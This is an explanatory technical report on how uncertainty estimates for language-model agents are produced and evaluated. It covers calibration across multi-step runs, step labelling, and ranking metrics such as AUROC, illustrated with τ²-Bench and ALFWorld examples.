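# How to evaluate uncertainty estimates for language-model agents, and how the evaluation itself can fail

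## What an uncertainty estimate for an agent is, and what it means to evaluate one

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, reading their output, and writing to a user until the task ends. An uncertainty estimate for such an agent is a number, produced during or after an attempt, for how likely the attempt is to succeed. These estimates are of practical interest because an agent that books flights or edits a database can do things that are hard to undo. If the estimate is low before such an action, the agent could stop and ask, or hand the task to a person.

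Most methods for producing these estimates come from single-turn question answering, where a model gives one answer to one question. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected a core set of 120 papers and found almost nothing on agents before 2024, then fast growth through 2025 and 2026. They also argue that a score on the final step comes too late, because an estimate is needed while the agent can still change what it does next. Researchers agree less on how to judge the estimates than on how to produce them. Some want an estimate to rank failing attempts below successful ones, some want stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, some want the right probability at every step, and others care only whether the estimate leads to better decisions. All four approaches rely on the same few definitions, which one example can introduce.

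### One run of a flight-booking agent

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test bed of simulated customer-service jobs. Its airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy and twelve tools, six that only read the database and six that change it. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent never sees.

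Suppose a customer writes that she needs to fly to San Francisco on Friday. The run below is invented and shorter than most real runs, but it uses the kinds of action that *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists for this domain.

1. The agent asks for her user ID and looks up her profile.
2. It searches for flights and finds nothing direct within her budget.
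3. It asks whether a connection would do, and she agrees.
4. It calls the booking tool and confirms the reservation.

The whole attempt is called a run, or trajectory. The prefix is everything that has happened up to a given step. At step 2, it contains her request, her ID, her profile and the search results. The outcome Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. For airline tasks, a program decides this after the conversation ends. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the two checks that a run must pass: the database must be in the right final state, and the agent must have told the customer everything she needed to know. Y does not depend on how the agent got there, so it would still be 1 if the agent had booked the connection without asking and happened to guess her wishes correctly.

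At each step t, an estimator outputs a number F_t, its estimate of the probability that the run will succeed. The sequence of these numbers is the confidence trace. Suppose the trace for the booking run is 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90.

### The true success probability

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define what F_t ought to equal:

q_t = P(Y = 1 | prefix up to step t)

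The agent and its environment stay fixed, and the probability covers everything that could still happen. If we paused the booking run just after the flight search, let the same agent continue from there 100 times, and saw 40 continuations succeed, we would estimate q_2 at about 0.40. Measuring q_2 this way takes a lot of computation, because even 100 continuations leave a standard error of about five percentage points, and each prefix of each run needs its own set of continuations.

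So q_t is a property of an agent, a task and an environment together, not of how confident the agent sounds. It changes if someone swaps the model, rewrites the prompt or replaces the simulated customer.

This probability can also rise or fall during a run. Suppose that after the search, the agent asks about connections in half of all continuations, and 80% of those succeed. In the other half it books an expensive direct flight, and all of those fail. Then q_2 = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40. One step later the value is 0.80 or 0, depending on what the agent did. An accurate estimate has to drop after a harmful action and rise after a useful discovery, so a falling trace does not by itself show that the estimator is bad. However, an accurate trace has no predictable drift, because if the prefix implied that q would be higher on average at the next step, q would already be higher now. Mathematicians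 call such a process a martingale.

On a benchmark, q_t depends on how much randomness remains and on what counts as part of the history. Barres and colleagues ran every task four times with the models' temperature at zero, a setting meant to make output repeatable, and scores still fell as they required more of the runs to succeed. If the agent and environment both repeated themselves exactly, q_t would be 0 or 1 from the first step. Raghu and colleagues count the task instance as part of the history, and restarting a τ²-bench run from a prefix brings back the same customer, whose instructions may already determine whether she accepts a connection. The agent has not seen those instructions, so it can reason flawlessly from what it has seen and still misjudge the share of restarts that would succeed.

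Oh and colleagues start from a different quantity. They define the uncertainty of a run as the joint uncertainty of everything in it, which the chain rule for entropy turns into a sum:

U(run) = U(task and first request) + Σ_t [ U(action at t | history) + U(observation at t | action and state) ]

Here U is typically entropy, a measure of how widely the possibilities spread. It measures uncertainty about what will happen, which can differ from uncertainty about success. An agent might look up two facts in either order and phrase its question in a dozen ways, which raises the entropy without making failure more likely. Or it might misread the policy and be quite certain to book a fare that the policy forbids, so that entropy is low and q_t is near zero. Oh and colleagues describe the first case, where many actions are valid, as an open problem. They require successful runs to show lower uncertainty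 on average than failed ones, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested.

### How estimators get their numbers

The cheapest source is the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, roughly pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. For a step of L tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

U = (1/L) Σ_j −log p(token_j)

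Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 have negative log-probabilities of 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.40. Entropy also takes into account the tokens the model could have written instead; Oh and colleagues compute it from the five most likely tokens. They average both measures over the steps of a run. The model already calculates these probabilities, so the measures need almost no extra computation, but most proprietary models do not expose token probabilities consistently. A value of 0.40 describes how surprising the wording was, not how likely the run is to succeed. To use it as F_t, an evaluator must first fit a conversion to a success probability on runs with known outcomes.

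Stated confidence avoids both problems by asking the model for a probability in words. It needs only a short extra reply per step and access to the model's text. Oh and colleagues point out that it has little theoretical grounding, and they argue that it becomes inflated as the history grows and fills with noisy observations. A less obvious problem is that their prompt asks how likely the current response or action is to be correct, not how likely the run is to succeed. Asking the customer for her user ID is almost certainly correct, even if the run has only a 70% chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) estimates a third quantity, the probability that the run so far is free of critical errors. The outcome Y records only whether the run eventually succeeded, so an estimator can score badly because it estimates one of the other two quantities.

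The third family measures agreement. The model produces several candidates for the same step, and the more they differ, the higher the uncertainty. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, first groups candidates by meaning so that rephrasing does not count as disagreement. If four of five samples call the flight search and one asks for a date, the entropy over those two meanings is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), about 0.50. If all five agree, the entropy is zero, even if they all make the same mistake. Simple agreement can be measured from the text alone, though some versions weight the groups by token probabilities. The model has to generate several candidates at every step, which Oh and colleagues consider prohibitive on long runs.

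All of these were first developed to measure uncertainty about a single answer. Three newer methods are designed to carry uncertainty from one step to the next.

SAUP, from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, takes a step score U_i, normally from token probabilities, and combines the N steps of a run as a weighted root mean square:

U_agent = √( (1/N) Σ_i (W_i U_i)² )

Squaring gives large values more influence. With equal weights, step scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.35 and a root mean square of 0.44. The weights W_i are meant to reflect how far the agent has strayed. A small language model measures the distance between the original question and the run so far, and the distance between an action and the observation that came back. The sum of these distances can serve as the weight. Alternatively, a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series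 of measurements, sorts each step into one of three states: on track, moderately off, or far off. That version needs training runs in which people have labelled the state of every step. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) object to this requirement in *UProp* because an agent in a new domain comes without such labels.

Their own method, UProp, splits the uncertainty of the decision y_t, given the instruction x, in two:

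H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, x) + Σ_i I(y_t ; y_i | y_{i+1} … y_{t−1}, x)

The first term, the intrinsic part, is the uncertainty that remains at step t once the earlier decisions are known. The second is the inherited part, where I stands for mutual information, the amount that an earlier decision reveals about the present one. In the booking run, whether the agent asks about connections at step 3 largely determines what it books at step 4, so uncertainty about step 3 carries over to step 4. An exact calculation would have to explore every branch, and the number of branches grows exponentially. UProp instead samples N decisions at each step and continues from one of them until the run ends, then averages over several such runs. It estimates the inherited part from how far the rejected samples lie from the chosen one, and it corrects for length because longer runs would otherwise accumulate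 more uncertainty. The derivation assumes that the environment always responds to the same decisions in the same way, which is only roughly true of a customer who replies in free text.

The SAUP and UProp papers report that their methods separate right from wrong results better than single-step measures do, by up to 20% for SAUP and by 2.3% to 11% for UProp on a common ranking measure. SAUP's agents ran on Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and UProp's on models such as GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. Much of the testing was on question answering with a search tool, and none of the tasks had a customer who could change the course of the run.

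AUQ, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the model's stated confidence to guide the agent. At each step the model gives an action, a confidence and a short explanation of its doubts, and all three stay in its memory for later steps. When the confidence falls below a threshold, usually 0.8 or more, the model generates three new attempts in parallel that address the stated doubts, and the method favours an action that is both frequent among them and stated with high confidence. If the score is still too low, the model reloads the full history and tries again. This adds little overhead on easy steps but causes delays on hard ones, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models below about seven billion parameters are less able to express doubt. AUQ is awkward to evaluate because it alters the run it is estimating. A low confidence may trigger a correction that lets the run succeed, which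 makes the low confidence look like an error. The relevant q_t is therefore the one for the agent with the correction mechanism switched on.

The table compares the computation each method needs for a 20-step run, assuming ten samples per step for methods that sample and five complete runs for UProp.

| Estimator | Access | Extra work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | A score per step, not a probability |
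| Stated confidence | Text | 20 short replies | A number from 0 to 1 per step |
| Agreement across samples | Text; for some versions token probabilities | 200 generated actions in place of 20 | A score per step |
| SAUP | Token probabilities; labelled steps for the Markov version | Two distance measurements per step | One score per run |
| UProp | Repeated sampling, an environment that can restart; token probabilities for entropy | 1,000 generated actions in place of 20 | One score per task |
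| AUQ | Text | A confidence and explanation per step, at least three new attempts at each doubtful step | A number from 0 to 1 per step, and a changed run |

### From a trace to one number

Many evaluations require a single number per run. Zhang and colleagues define three rules, called aggregators, for reducing a trace to that number. "Last" keeps the final value, on the view that reliability depends on the final decision. "Mean" averages the steps. "Minimum" keeps the lowest value, on the view that a run is no more reliable than its most doubtful step. Here is the booking run next to a second one that goes well until the booking tool returns an error.

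| Trace | Last | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The first run recovered from its trouble and the second ended in it, but the two have the same mean and minimum because neither measure depends on the order of the steps. The last value differs between the runs, but it leaves out the low confidence at step 2, when a person could most usefully have stepped in. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so long runs tend to have low minimums even if nothing has gone wrong.

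The choice can change which method scores better. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Zhang and colleagues compared full AUQ with a memory-only version, which records doubts but has no reconsideration step. The memory-only version had the smaller gap between confidence and observed success under "last" (0.109 against 0.174), but the full version had the smaller gap under "minimum" (0.093 against 0.104). The second difference is small and the table has no error bars, so it may be noise, but a reader who saw only one column would have drawn a firm conclusion from it.

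### Whose uncertainty, and what an evaluator consists of

Writers also use "uncertainty" for two other things that come up in the same experiments. One is a judge's uncertainty about its verdict. A program judges the airline tasks, but many tasks have no such check. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro grade the finished reports for 100 research assignments. A grader like this may give only a 60% probability that a report is good. This uncertainty is about a finished report, and a more careful grader could remove it without any change to the agent.

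The other is the error bar on a benchmark score. GPT-4.1 solved 56% of the airline tasks in the tests of Barres and colleagues. With 50 tasks and one run of each, that score has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Adding tasks would shrink the error but wouldn't change the agent's chance of success in the booking run after its flight search, which would still be 0.40. This report is about evaluating estimates of a particular run's chance of success. The other two kinds of uncertainty make that evaluation less reliable, because an uncertain judge may mislabel outcomes and a small benchmark makes any comparison between estimators shaky.

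An evaluator cannot observe q_t directly. Each run gives only one outcome, 0 or 1, and a single success does not refute a forecast of 0.40. The evaluator therefore needs many runs, as well as a metric, a set of outcome labels and a choice of which runs to include. The metric can miss the fault that matters. For example, halving every probability does not change the score on a pure ranking measure. The labels can also be wrong. In 13 of 100 airline conversations that Barres and colleagues had annotators check, the simulated customer made a mistake that ruled out success whatever the agent did. Finally, the choice of runs can make an estimator look better than it is, for instance when the evaluator drops every run that hit a step limit and so removes many of the runs in which the agent was struggling.

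## Why a run of many steps is harder to evaluate than a single answer

For a single answer, an evaluator compares one confidence with one label. A run of 20 steps can produce 20 confidences but, on most benchmarks, only one label. Checking the confidence at each step and multiplying the results assumes that the steps are independent, which is a poor assumption because each step starts from whatever the earlier steps left behind. The multiplication does show how quickly small risks add up. Lin and colleagues calculate that, if steps were independent, an agent with a 99% chance of success at every step would complete about 90% of 10-step runs, 61% of 50-step runs and 37% of 100-step runs.

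### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Step confidences are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the steps given a confidence of 0.7 succeed. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that an estimator can be calibrated at every step and still give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. In their example, one hidden coin decides the outcome of both steps an agent takes, and the run succeeds only if both steps do.

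Even if an agent's confidence is calibrated at every step, multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. Suppose a run has two steps, both must succeed, and a single fair coin flip decides both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated at each step. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds with probability 1/2. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, a confidence of 1/2 is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed.

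For two steps with overall success rates p1 and p2 and correlation ρ between their outcomes, the exact probability that both succeed is

p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1))√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the ordinary product and the second corrects for dependence. In the coin example, ρ = 1 gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and ρ = −1 gives 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, the product is 0.81, but the true probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. With these success rates, that probability must lie between 0.80, if the two steps never fail in the same run, and 0.90, if they always fail together.

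Positive correlation between step failures seems the more likely case for agents. A booking agent that misreads the travel date will probably search for the wrong flights and then book one of them. Because its failures occur together in the same runs, more runs have no failures than if the steps failed independently, so multiplying the steps' success probabilities underestimates the chance that a whole run succeeds.

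With three or more steps, knowing each step's success rate and the correlation between every pair is not enough to determine the probability that all the steps succeed. Suppose two separate fair coins decide whether steps 1 and 2 succeed, and step 3 succeeds if exactly one of them did and fails otherwise. Each step succeeds half the time, and every pair is uncorrelated. Multiplying the three success rates gives 1/8, but the true probability is 0 because step 3 fails whenever steps 1 and 2 both succeed.

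### Why the error is hard to bound on long runs

Let r_k be the chance that step k succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. The product of r_1, r_2 and so on up to the last step is exactly the probability that all steps succeed, however strongly they depend on each other. For example, if one fair coin flip decides two steps and both succeed on heads, r_1 is 1/2 and r_2 is 1, so the product is 1/2, which is correct.

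r_k is hard to estimate because only runs with no failure so far carry information about it. If 10% of the remaining failure-free runs fail at each step, only about 120 of 1,000 runs are left after 20 steps. An evaluator can estimate the overall success rate p_k from many more runs, so it would help to know how much error comes from using p_k in place of r_k.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound. In words, the product of the overall rates differs from the true probability by at most the sum of the gaps between r_k and p_k over all steps after the first. Each gap depends on three quantities: how strongly success at step k correlates with having had no earlier failure (ρ_k), how variable the outcome of step k is, and how likely a run is to arrive at step k without a failure (R):

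r_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1−p_k)) √((1−R)/R)

The last factor makes the bound weak for long runs. It is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still free of failures, 1 when half are, and 3 when only 10% are, so the same correlation produces a gap nine times as large late in a run as near the start. The bound also counts late gaps in full, while the exact formula gives them little weight because few runs get that far without a failure. In a typical 20-step case, the bound exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, and it is then uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

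The points above concern true success rates. When an estimator multiplies stated confidences instead, the errors in those confidences carry into the product, and they may be much larger than the effect of dependence between steps.

### How strongly steps depend on each other in practice

Lin and colleagues found almost no direct measurements of this dependence between step errors in the literature, so they ran two experiments. In one, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, either all in one conversation or each in its own. Because the questions were unrelated, one error could cause another only through a shared conversation. The questions were either school mathematics problems or trivia, giving four conditions of 150 chains each. Step errors were clearly correlated only for mathematics in a shared conversation, with ρ = 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). This is weak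 evidence, because one such result in four tests could easily be chance and the analysis did not correct for multiple tests.

The same experiment shows that overconfidence can cause much more error than dependence. The average gap between confidence and observed success was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions, but 0.36 to 0.53 after the confidences were multiplied over a chain. In the condition with correlated errors, overconfidence accounted for 0.468 of the error in the product and dependence for 0.048. A simple learned rule for combining the four confidences removed most of the error even though it ignored dependence.

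The other experiment used ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, where an agent must deal with the results of its earlier actions. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B made 416 on the same 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps. The environment includes a planner that computes how many actions remain before the goal, which gives an exact label for each step. The table shows the correlation between success at a step and having had no earlier failure, under three definitions of success. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole games.

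| A step succeeds if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| The environment allows the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| It shortens the remaining plan | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

These figures compare repeated runs of the same game, which matters because differences in difficulty create correlation even when no error causes another. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and never fail, while the other half have an independent 20% chance of failure at each step. The overall success rate per step is 90%, which over ten steps would give 35% of runs without a failure. The true share is 55%, because all of the easy runs and about a tenth of the hard ones have no failures. In the Qwen runs, pooling all games raised the correlation under the most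 lenient definition from 0.035 to 0.079, so difficulty probably explains a good part of the pooled figure.

Small correlations still had a visible effect. Under the lenient definition, the product for Qwen at step 20 was 0.490, while the true probability of no failed step was 0.622. At step 50 the two values were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low both times, as expected with positive correlation. The error stayed at about 0.13, but the bound on it grew from 0.233 to 0.757, so by the end of the run the bound was a poor guide to the size of the error.

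The evidence comes from two fairly small models on one simulated benchmark. The Llama run also lost 96 of its planned 512 episodes because the experimenters dropped a whole batch whenever a single planner call took longer than two minutes. The results do show that the strength of the dependence varies several-fold with the definition of a successful step, and no single definition is obviously right.

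### What counts as a successful step

Under a local-goal label, a step succeeds if it does what it was meant to do. For example, a flight search succeeds if it returns the flights for the right date. An evaluator can usually check this as soon as the step is over, but successful steps don't guarantee a successful run. If a customer wants a return trip and the agent spends her entire budget on a valid outbound ticket, the booking step succeeds but the run fails, because she has no money left for the flight back.

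Lin and colleagues compare this with a survival label, which is 1 as long as success is still possible from the current prefix. The expensive ticket now gets a 0. Step 1 also gets a 0 in the coin example where the steps succeed on opposite sides, because success at step 1 guarantees failure at step 2. A confidence of 1/2 is no longer calibrated there, so the contradiction disappears. Survival labels compose, meaning that a run succeeds exactly when all of its labels are 1, since a successful run never passes through a state from which success is impossible. However, an evaluator can't assign the label from the step alone. They have to know what could still happen later, which is close to the question that the estimator was supposed to answer.

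Lin and colleagues conclude that the survival label removes the composition problem, but it does so only for the labels, not for calibrated confidences. In the example where one coin makes both steps succeed on heads, the survival labels are the same as the local ones, and a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated at both steps. The product is still 1/4, although the run succeeds half the time. Multiplying counts one failure twice, because a run that can no longer succeed after step 1 also cannot succeed after step 2. Even with survival labels, the probabilities that multiply correctly are the conditional ones, r_k.

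### When agents repair their own errors

Multiplying local-goal labels also assumes that a failed step can never be corrected. But agents retry failed calls and change their plans. If the booking agent searches for the wrong date, notices, and searches again, one step has failed but the run can still succeed. The product therefore underestimates the run's chance of success, possibly by a lot. With ten independent steps at 90% each, the product is 0.35. If the agent fully repairs half of its errors, its true chance is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60.

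Most runs in which the agent repaired an error still failed, however. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, Lin and colleagues checked whether the remaining plan ever became as short again as it had been before the first error. It did in 60% of these runs for Qwen (201 runs, 95% interval 51% to 69%) and in 63% for Llama (258 runs, 56% to 70%). But only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to agents using up their steps undoing the damage. Difficulty may also play a part, since a hard game can cause both the early error and the eventual failure. Either way, a label that treats errors as permanent would match most of these runs' outcomes, even though it would misstate most of the agents' positions in the game.

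When the models made their first error, their stated confidence in that action was high, averaging 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama.

### Who labels the steps

ALFWorld is unusual in having a planner that can label every step. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 benchmarks for agents and multi-turn interaction and found only four that evaluate every turn. Some others check a few milestones, but about three times as many evaluate the run only at the end. The reasons are mostly practical. Runs can exceed a hundred steps, a person may need a couple of hours just to understand the policy behind a task, and having a frontier model read every run is expensive.

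Cheaper labelling would not solve this problem, because judges may not mark the steps that matter for success. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this with software agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs where a test suite checks each fix. They took 47 failed runs of an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B and asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each. Then they measured q_t directly by letting the agent continue many times from a given step, with an average of 331 continuations per run.

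The judges named 95 distinct steps. The measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. Results were similar for 60 failed runs of a second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, with no drop at 63% of the labels. The measurement for any single step is rough, because most comparisons rest on about 16 continuations before the step and 16 after it. The standard error of the difference can therefore reach 0.18, and some small drops will have gone unnoticed. But large drops would have been far more common if the judges had usually found the step that caused the run to fail.

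The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most among pairs from different model generations, and they gave the same answer for 21 of 57 runs. The two newest judges reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs by the first agent and in all ten by the second. Shen and colleagues treat these reports as false alarms, but some may be real errors that the agent repaired, which a local-goal label would count and a survival label would not. A human annotator flagged at most one of the ten successful runs. However, the chance of success was measured at ten of the steps this annotator labelled, and it did not fall at five of them.

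Many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and no one step accounted for half of the loss. Representing this decline requires a probability at each step rather than a label of 0 or 1.

For most purposes, an evaluator can avoid labeling each step by comparing every forecast F_t with the final outcome Y, as evaluations at checkpoints do. This doesn't require assuming that errors are permanent. But all the forecasts in a run then share one outcome as their label, so 20 forecasts from one run provide much less evidence than 20 from separate runs.

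### Uncertainty in what users and tools return

When a model answers a question from memory, all the uncertainty is in the model and the question. An agent also depends on replies from tools and people. A search tool may return outdated prices, the same call may give a different result an hour later, and a customer may turn down the connection the agent's plan depended on. An estimator based only on the agent's actions misses this uncertainty until the reply arrives.

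One could use the agent's model to estimate how probable each incoming message was. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-Bench, where the customer is itself a language model, so the true probability of each message is available. For each run, they computed the average negative log-likelihood of the customer's messages under both the agent's model and the model that wrote them. The two distributions differed markedly, as one would expect, since the simulated customer works from its own hidden instructions. The gap would be harder to measure with a human customer, because no model can supply the true probabilities. Oh and colleagues suggest using an additional model to predict replies, and they see some promise in early results.

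UProp models dependence between steps but leaves out uncertainty about the replies, because Duan and colleagues assume that the same decisions always bring the same replies. Under that assumption, all of a run's uncertainty comes from the agent's decisions. For the customer who may or may not accept a connection, the method would overstate the agent's control over the outcome.

Replies can also reduce uncertainty. If the agent asks whether the customer would accept a connecting flight, the answer settles a question that the agent couldn't have settled by reasoning. Most methods that combine step scores don't account for this because they treat a question to the customer like any other action. Oh and colleagues averaged action uncertainty over the course of successful and failed τ²-Bench runs and found that the two groups looked much alike. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more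 steeply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. An agent's uncertainty can fall because it has stopped asking questions, as well as because it has learned what the customer wants.

### Several valid actions at one step

A factual question usually has one right answer, so disagreement among a model's samples suggests that its answer is unreliable. At most steps of a run, several actions are reasonable, so a high uncertainty score may only mean that the agent has more than one good option. Oh and colleagues consider this inherent to agent tasks, because a customer rarely specifies everything at the start and each intermediate step can therefore be reasonably interpreted in more than one way.

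Semantic entropy groups samples by meaning, and Lin and colleagues explain why this is harder for actions than for answers in words. Two differently written database queries may return identical results, and two identical queries may return different results if the database changes between them. Whether two clicks on a website are equivalent depends on the agent's goal. A model trained to detect when two sentences mean the same thing cannot determine whether two actions are equivalent, so each task needs its own rule for this.

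The problem affects labels as well as estimators. If an evaluator marks steps by comparing them with a reference solution, valid alternatives are marked as errors, and an estimator that is rightly confident in them loses points. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that even ALFWorld's exact labels depend on how one planner measures progress. These labels count a workable detour as a failed step.

### The same prefix, another agent or another step limit

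Unlike the correct label for a factual answer, which is the same whoever gave the answer, the value of q_t depends on the agent and its tools. Shen and colleagues also tie it to the number of steps remaining. Their two agents worked on the same 150 tasks, with the same surrounding program and a limit of 100 steps, and differed only in the language model. The first agent succeeded in 68% of its runs and the second in 34%. The first failed all eight attempts on 28 tasks, and the second did so on 65. An estimator tuned on the stronger agent could therefore assess a run's progress accurately and still greatly overestimate the weaker agent's chance of success.

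Under a step limit, an agent's chance of success can fall even when it has done nothing wrong, because too few steps remain. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 31% of the first agent's continuations and 58% of the second's ran out of steps. To see how much this affected the results, they repeated the measurement for ten runs of each agent and gave every continuation the full 100 steps. For the first agent, the largest drop in the chance of success stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four. For the second agent, it moved later in all ten. Some of what looked like an agent going wrong was therefore an effect of the approaching limit. Scoring the runs that a limit cuts off is a separate problem, but even for runs that finish, a forecast has no definite target until the evaluator states the limit.

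Tools limit what anyone can measure, because experimenters can restart an agent from the middle of a run only if they recreate the state of its environment exactly. Shen and colleagues managed this for 70 of the 94 runs they tried with the first agent. The other 24 had produced output that changed each time, and the study dropped them. Its measurements of q_t therefore come from runs in which the tools behaved predictably, inside containers with no network connection. An agent that deals with live websites or real customers can't be restarted this way.

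## The view that a good estimate ranks failures below successes

Because an evaluator can rarely measure q_t, most researchers check something easier: whether failed runs get lower confidence than successful ones.

Uncertainty scores don't have to be probabilities to rank an agent's runs. An entropy of 0.40, a stated confidence of 70% and four matching samples out of five mean different things, but each kind of score can put a set of runs in order, and an evaluator can compare the orders. A ranking also fits a common use of these estimates. If a company's agent makes 200 bookings a day and its staff have time to check 20, they need a list of the 20 least certain runs. That list is the same whether the last run on it has a 40% or a 60% chance of success.

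The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses it because it does not depend on a threshold for how low confidence must be to count as a warning.

### Three ranking measures on six runs

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half. A random score gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means failures tend to rank above successes.

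In the invented example below, two estimators score the same six runs. One uses the agent's stated confidence, and the other counts how many of ten resampled attempts agree with the run.

| Run | Outcome | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 0.95 | 10 |
| B | Success | 0.80 | 9 |
| C | Success | 0.70 | 5 |
| X | Failure | 0.90 | 8 |
| Y | Failure | 0.50 | 6 |
| Z | Failure | 0.30 | 3 |

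Three successes and three failures make nine pairs of one success and one failure. By stated confidence, A outranks all three failures, while B and C outrank Y and Z but not X. The success ranks higher in seven of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. By agreement, A and B outrank all three failures and C outranks only Z, which also makes seven pairs and gives the same AUROC.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) focuses on the runs that an evaluator would flag first. To compute it, an evaluator goes through the runs from least to most certain, records at each failure the share of runs so far that have failed, and averages those shares. Stated confidence ranks the failures Z and Y as the two least certain runs and X as the fifth, which gives (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. Agreement ranks the failures first, third and fourth, which gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81. A random score has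 an AUPRC of roughly the overall share of failures, so 0.5 would be poor here but excellent on a benchmark where 4% of runs fail. AUPRC can also be computed for detecting successes instead of failures, which gives different values, so a reported AUPRC means little unless the paper names the class.

To draw a risk-coverage curve, the evaluator keeps only the most confident runs and plots the share of them that failed (the risk) against the share of all runs kept (the coverage).

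| Runs kept | Risk, stated confidence | Risk, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 33% | 29% |

The two estimators have the same AUROC, but stated confidence has the higher AUPRC and agreement has the lower average risk. Staff who can check two of the six runs should use stated confidence, because it flags Y and Z, which both failed. If the company wants to let only two runs through unchecked, it should use agreement, because the two runs that agreement ranks highest both succeeded.

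The measures disagree less with real estimators. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on the three domains of τ²-Bench and on multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tool use. They ranked their estimators by AUROC, by AUPRC and by a summary of the risk-coverage curve. The median rank correlation with the AUROC ranking was 0.94 for AUPRC and 0.95 for the risk-coverage summary.

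### The τ²-Bench pilot

Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 once on each of 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, with Kimi-K2.5 playing the customer. They averaged each estimator's values over the steps of a run and compared that average with the run's outcome. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the standard error that AUROC would have if the estimates carried no information.

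| Agent and domain | Success rate | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy | Stated confidence | Standard error at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.509 | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.054 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.517 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 | 0.054 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 0.447 | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 | 0.055 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 0.965 | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 | 0.148 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the estimators are close to random in many cases. Only the GPT-4.1 telecom results are more than two standard errors above 0.5, and only those results were significant in the paper's own rank-correlation tests.

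The bottom row looks better than the retail results but is almost worthless as evidence. A success rate of 0.965 on 114 tasks means 110 successes and four failures. For m successes and n failures, the standard error at chance is

√( (m + n + 1) / (12mn) )

This is the single-group case of a formula from Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. With these numbers, the standard error is √(115 / (12 × 110 × 4)), or about 0.148, so the three results are only 0.5 to 1.1 standard errors above chance. Each failure is also in a quarter of all the pairs, so moving one failed run from the bottom of the list to the top would lower AUROC by 0.25.

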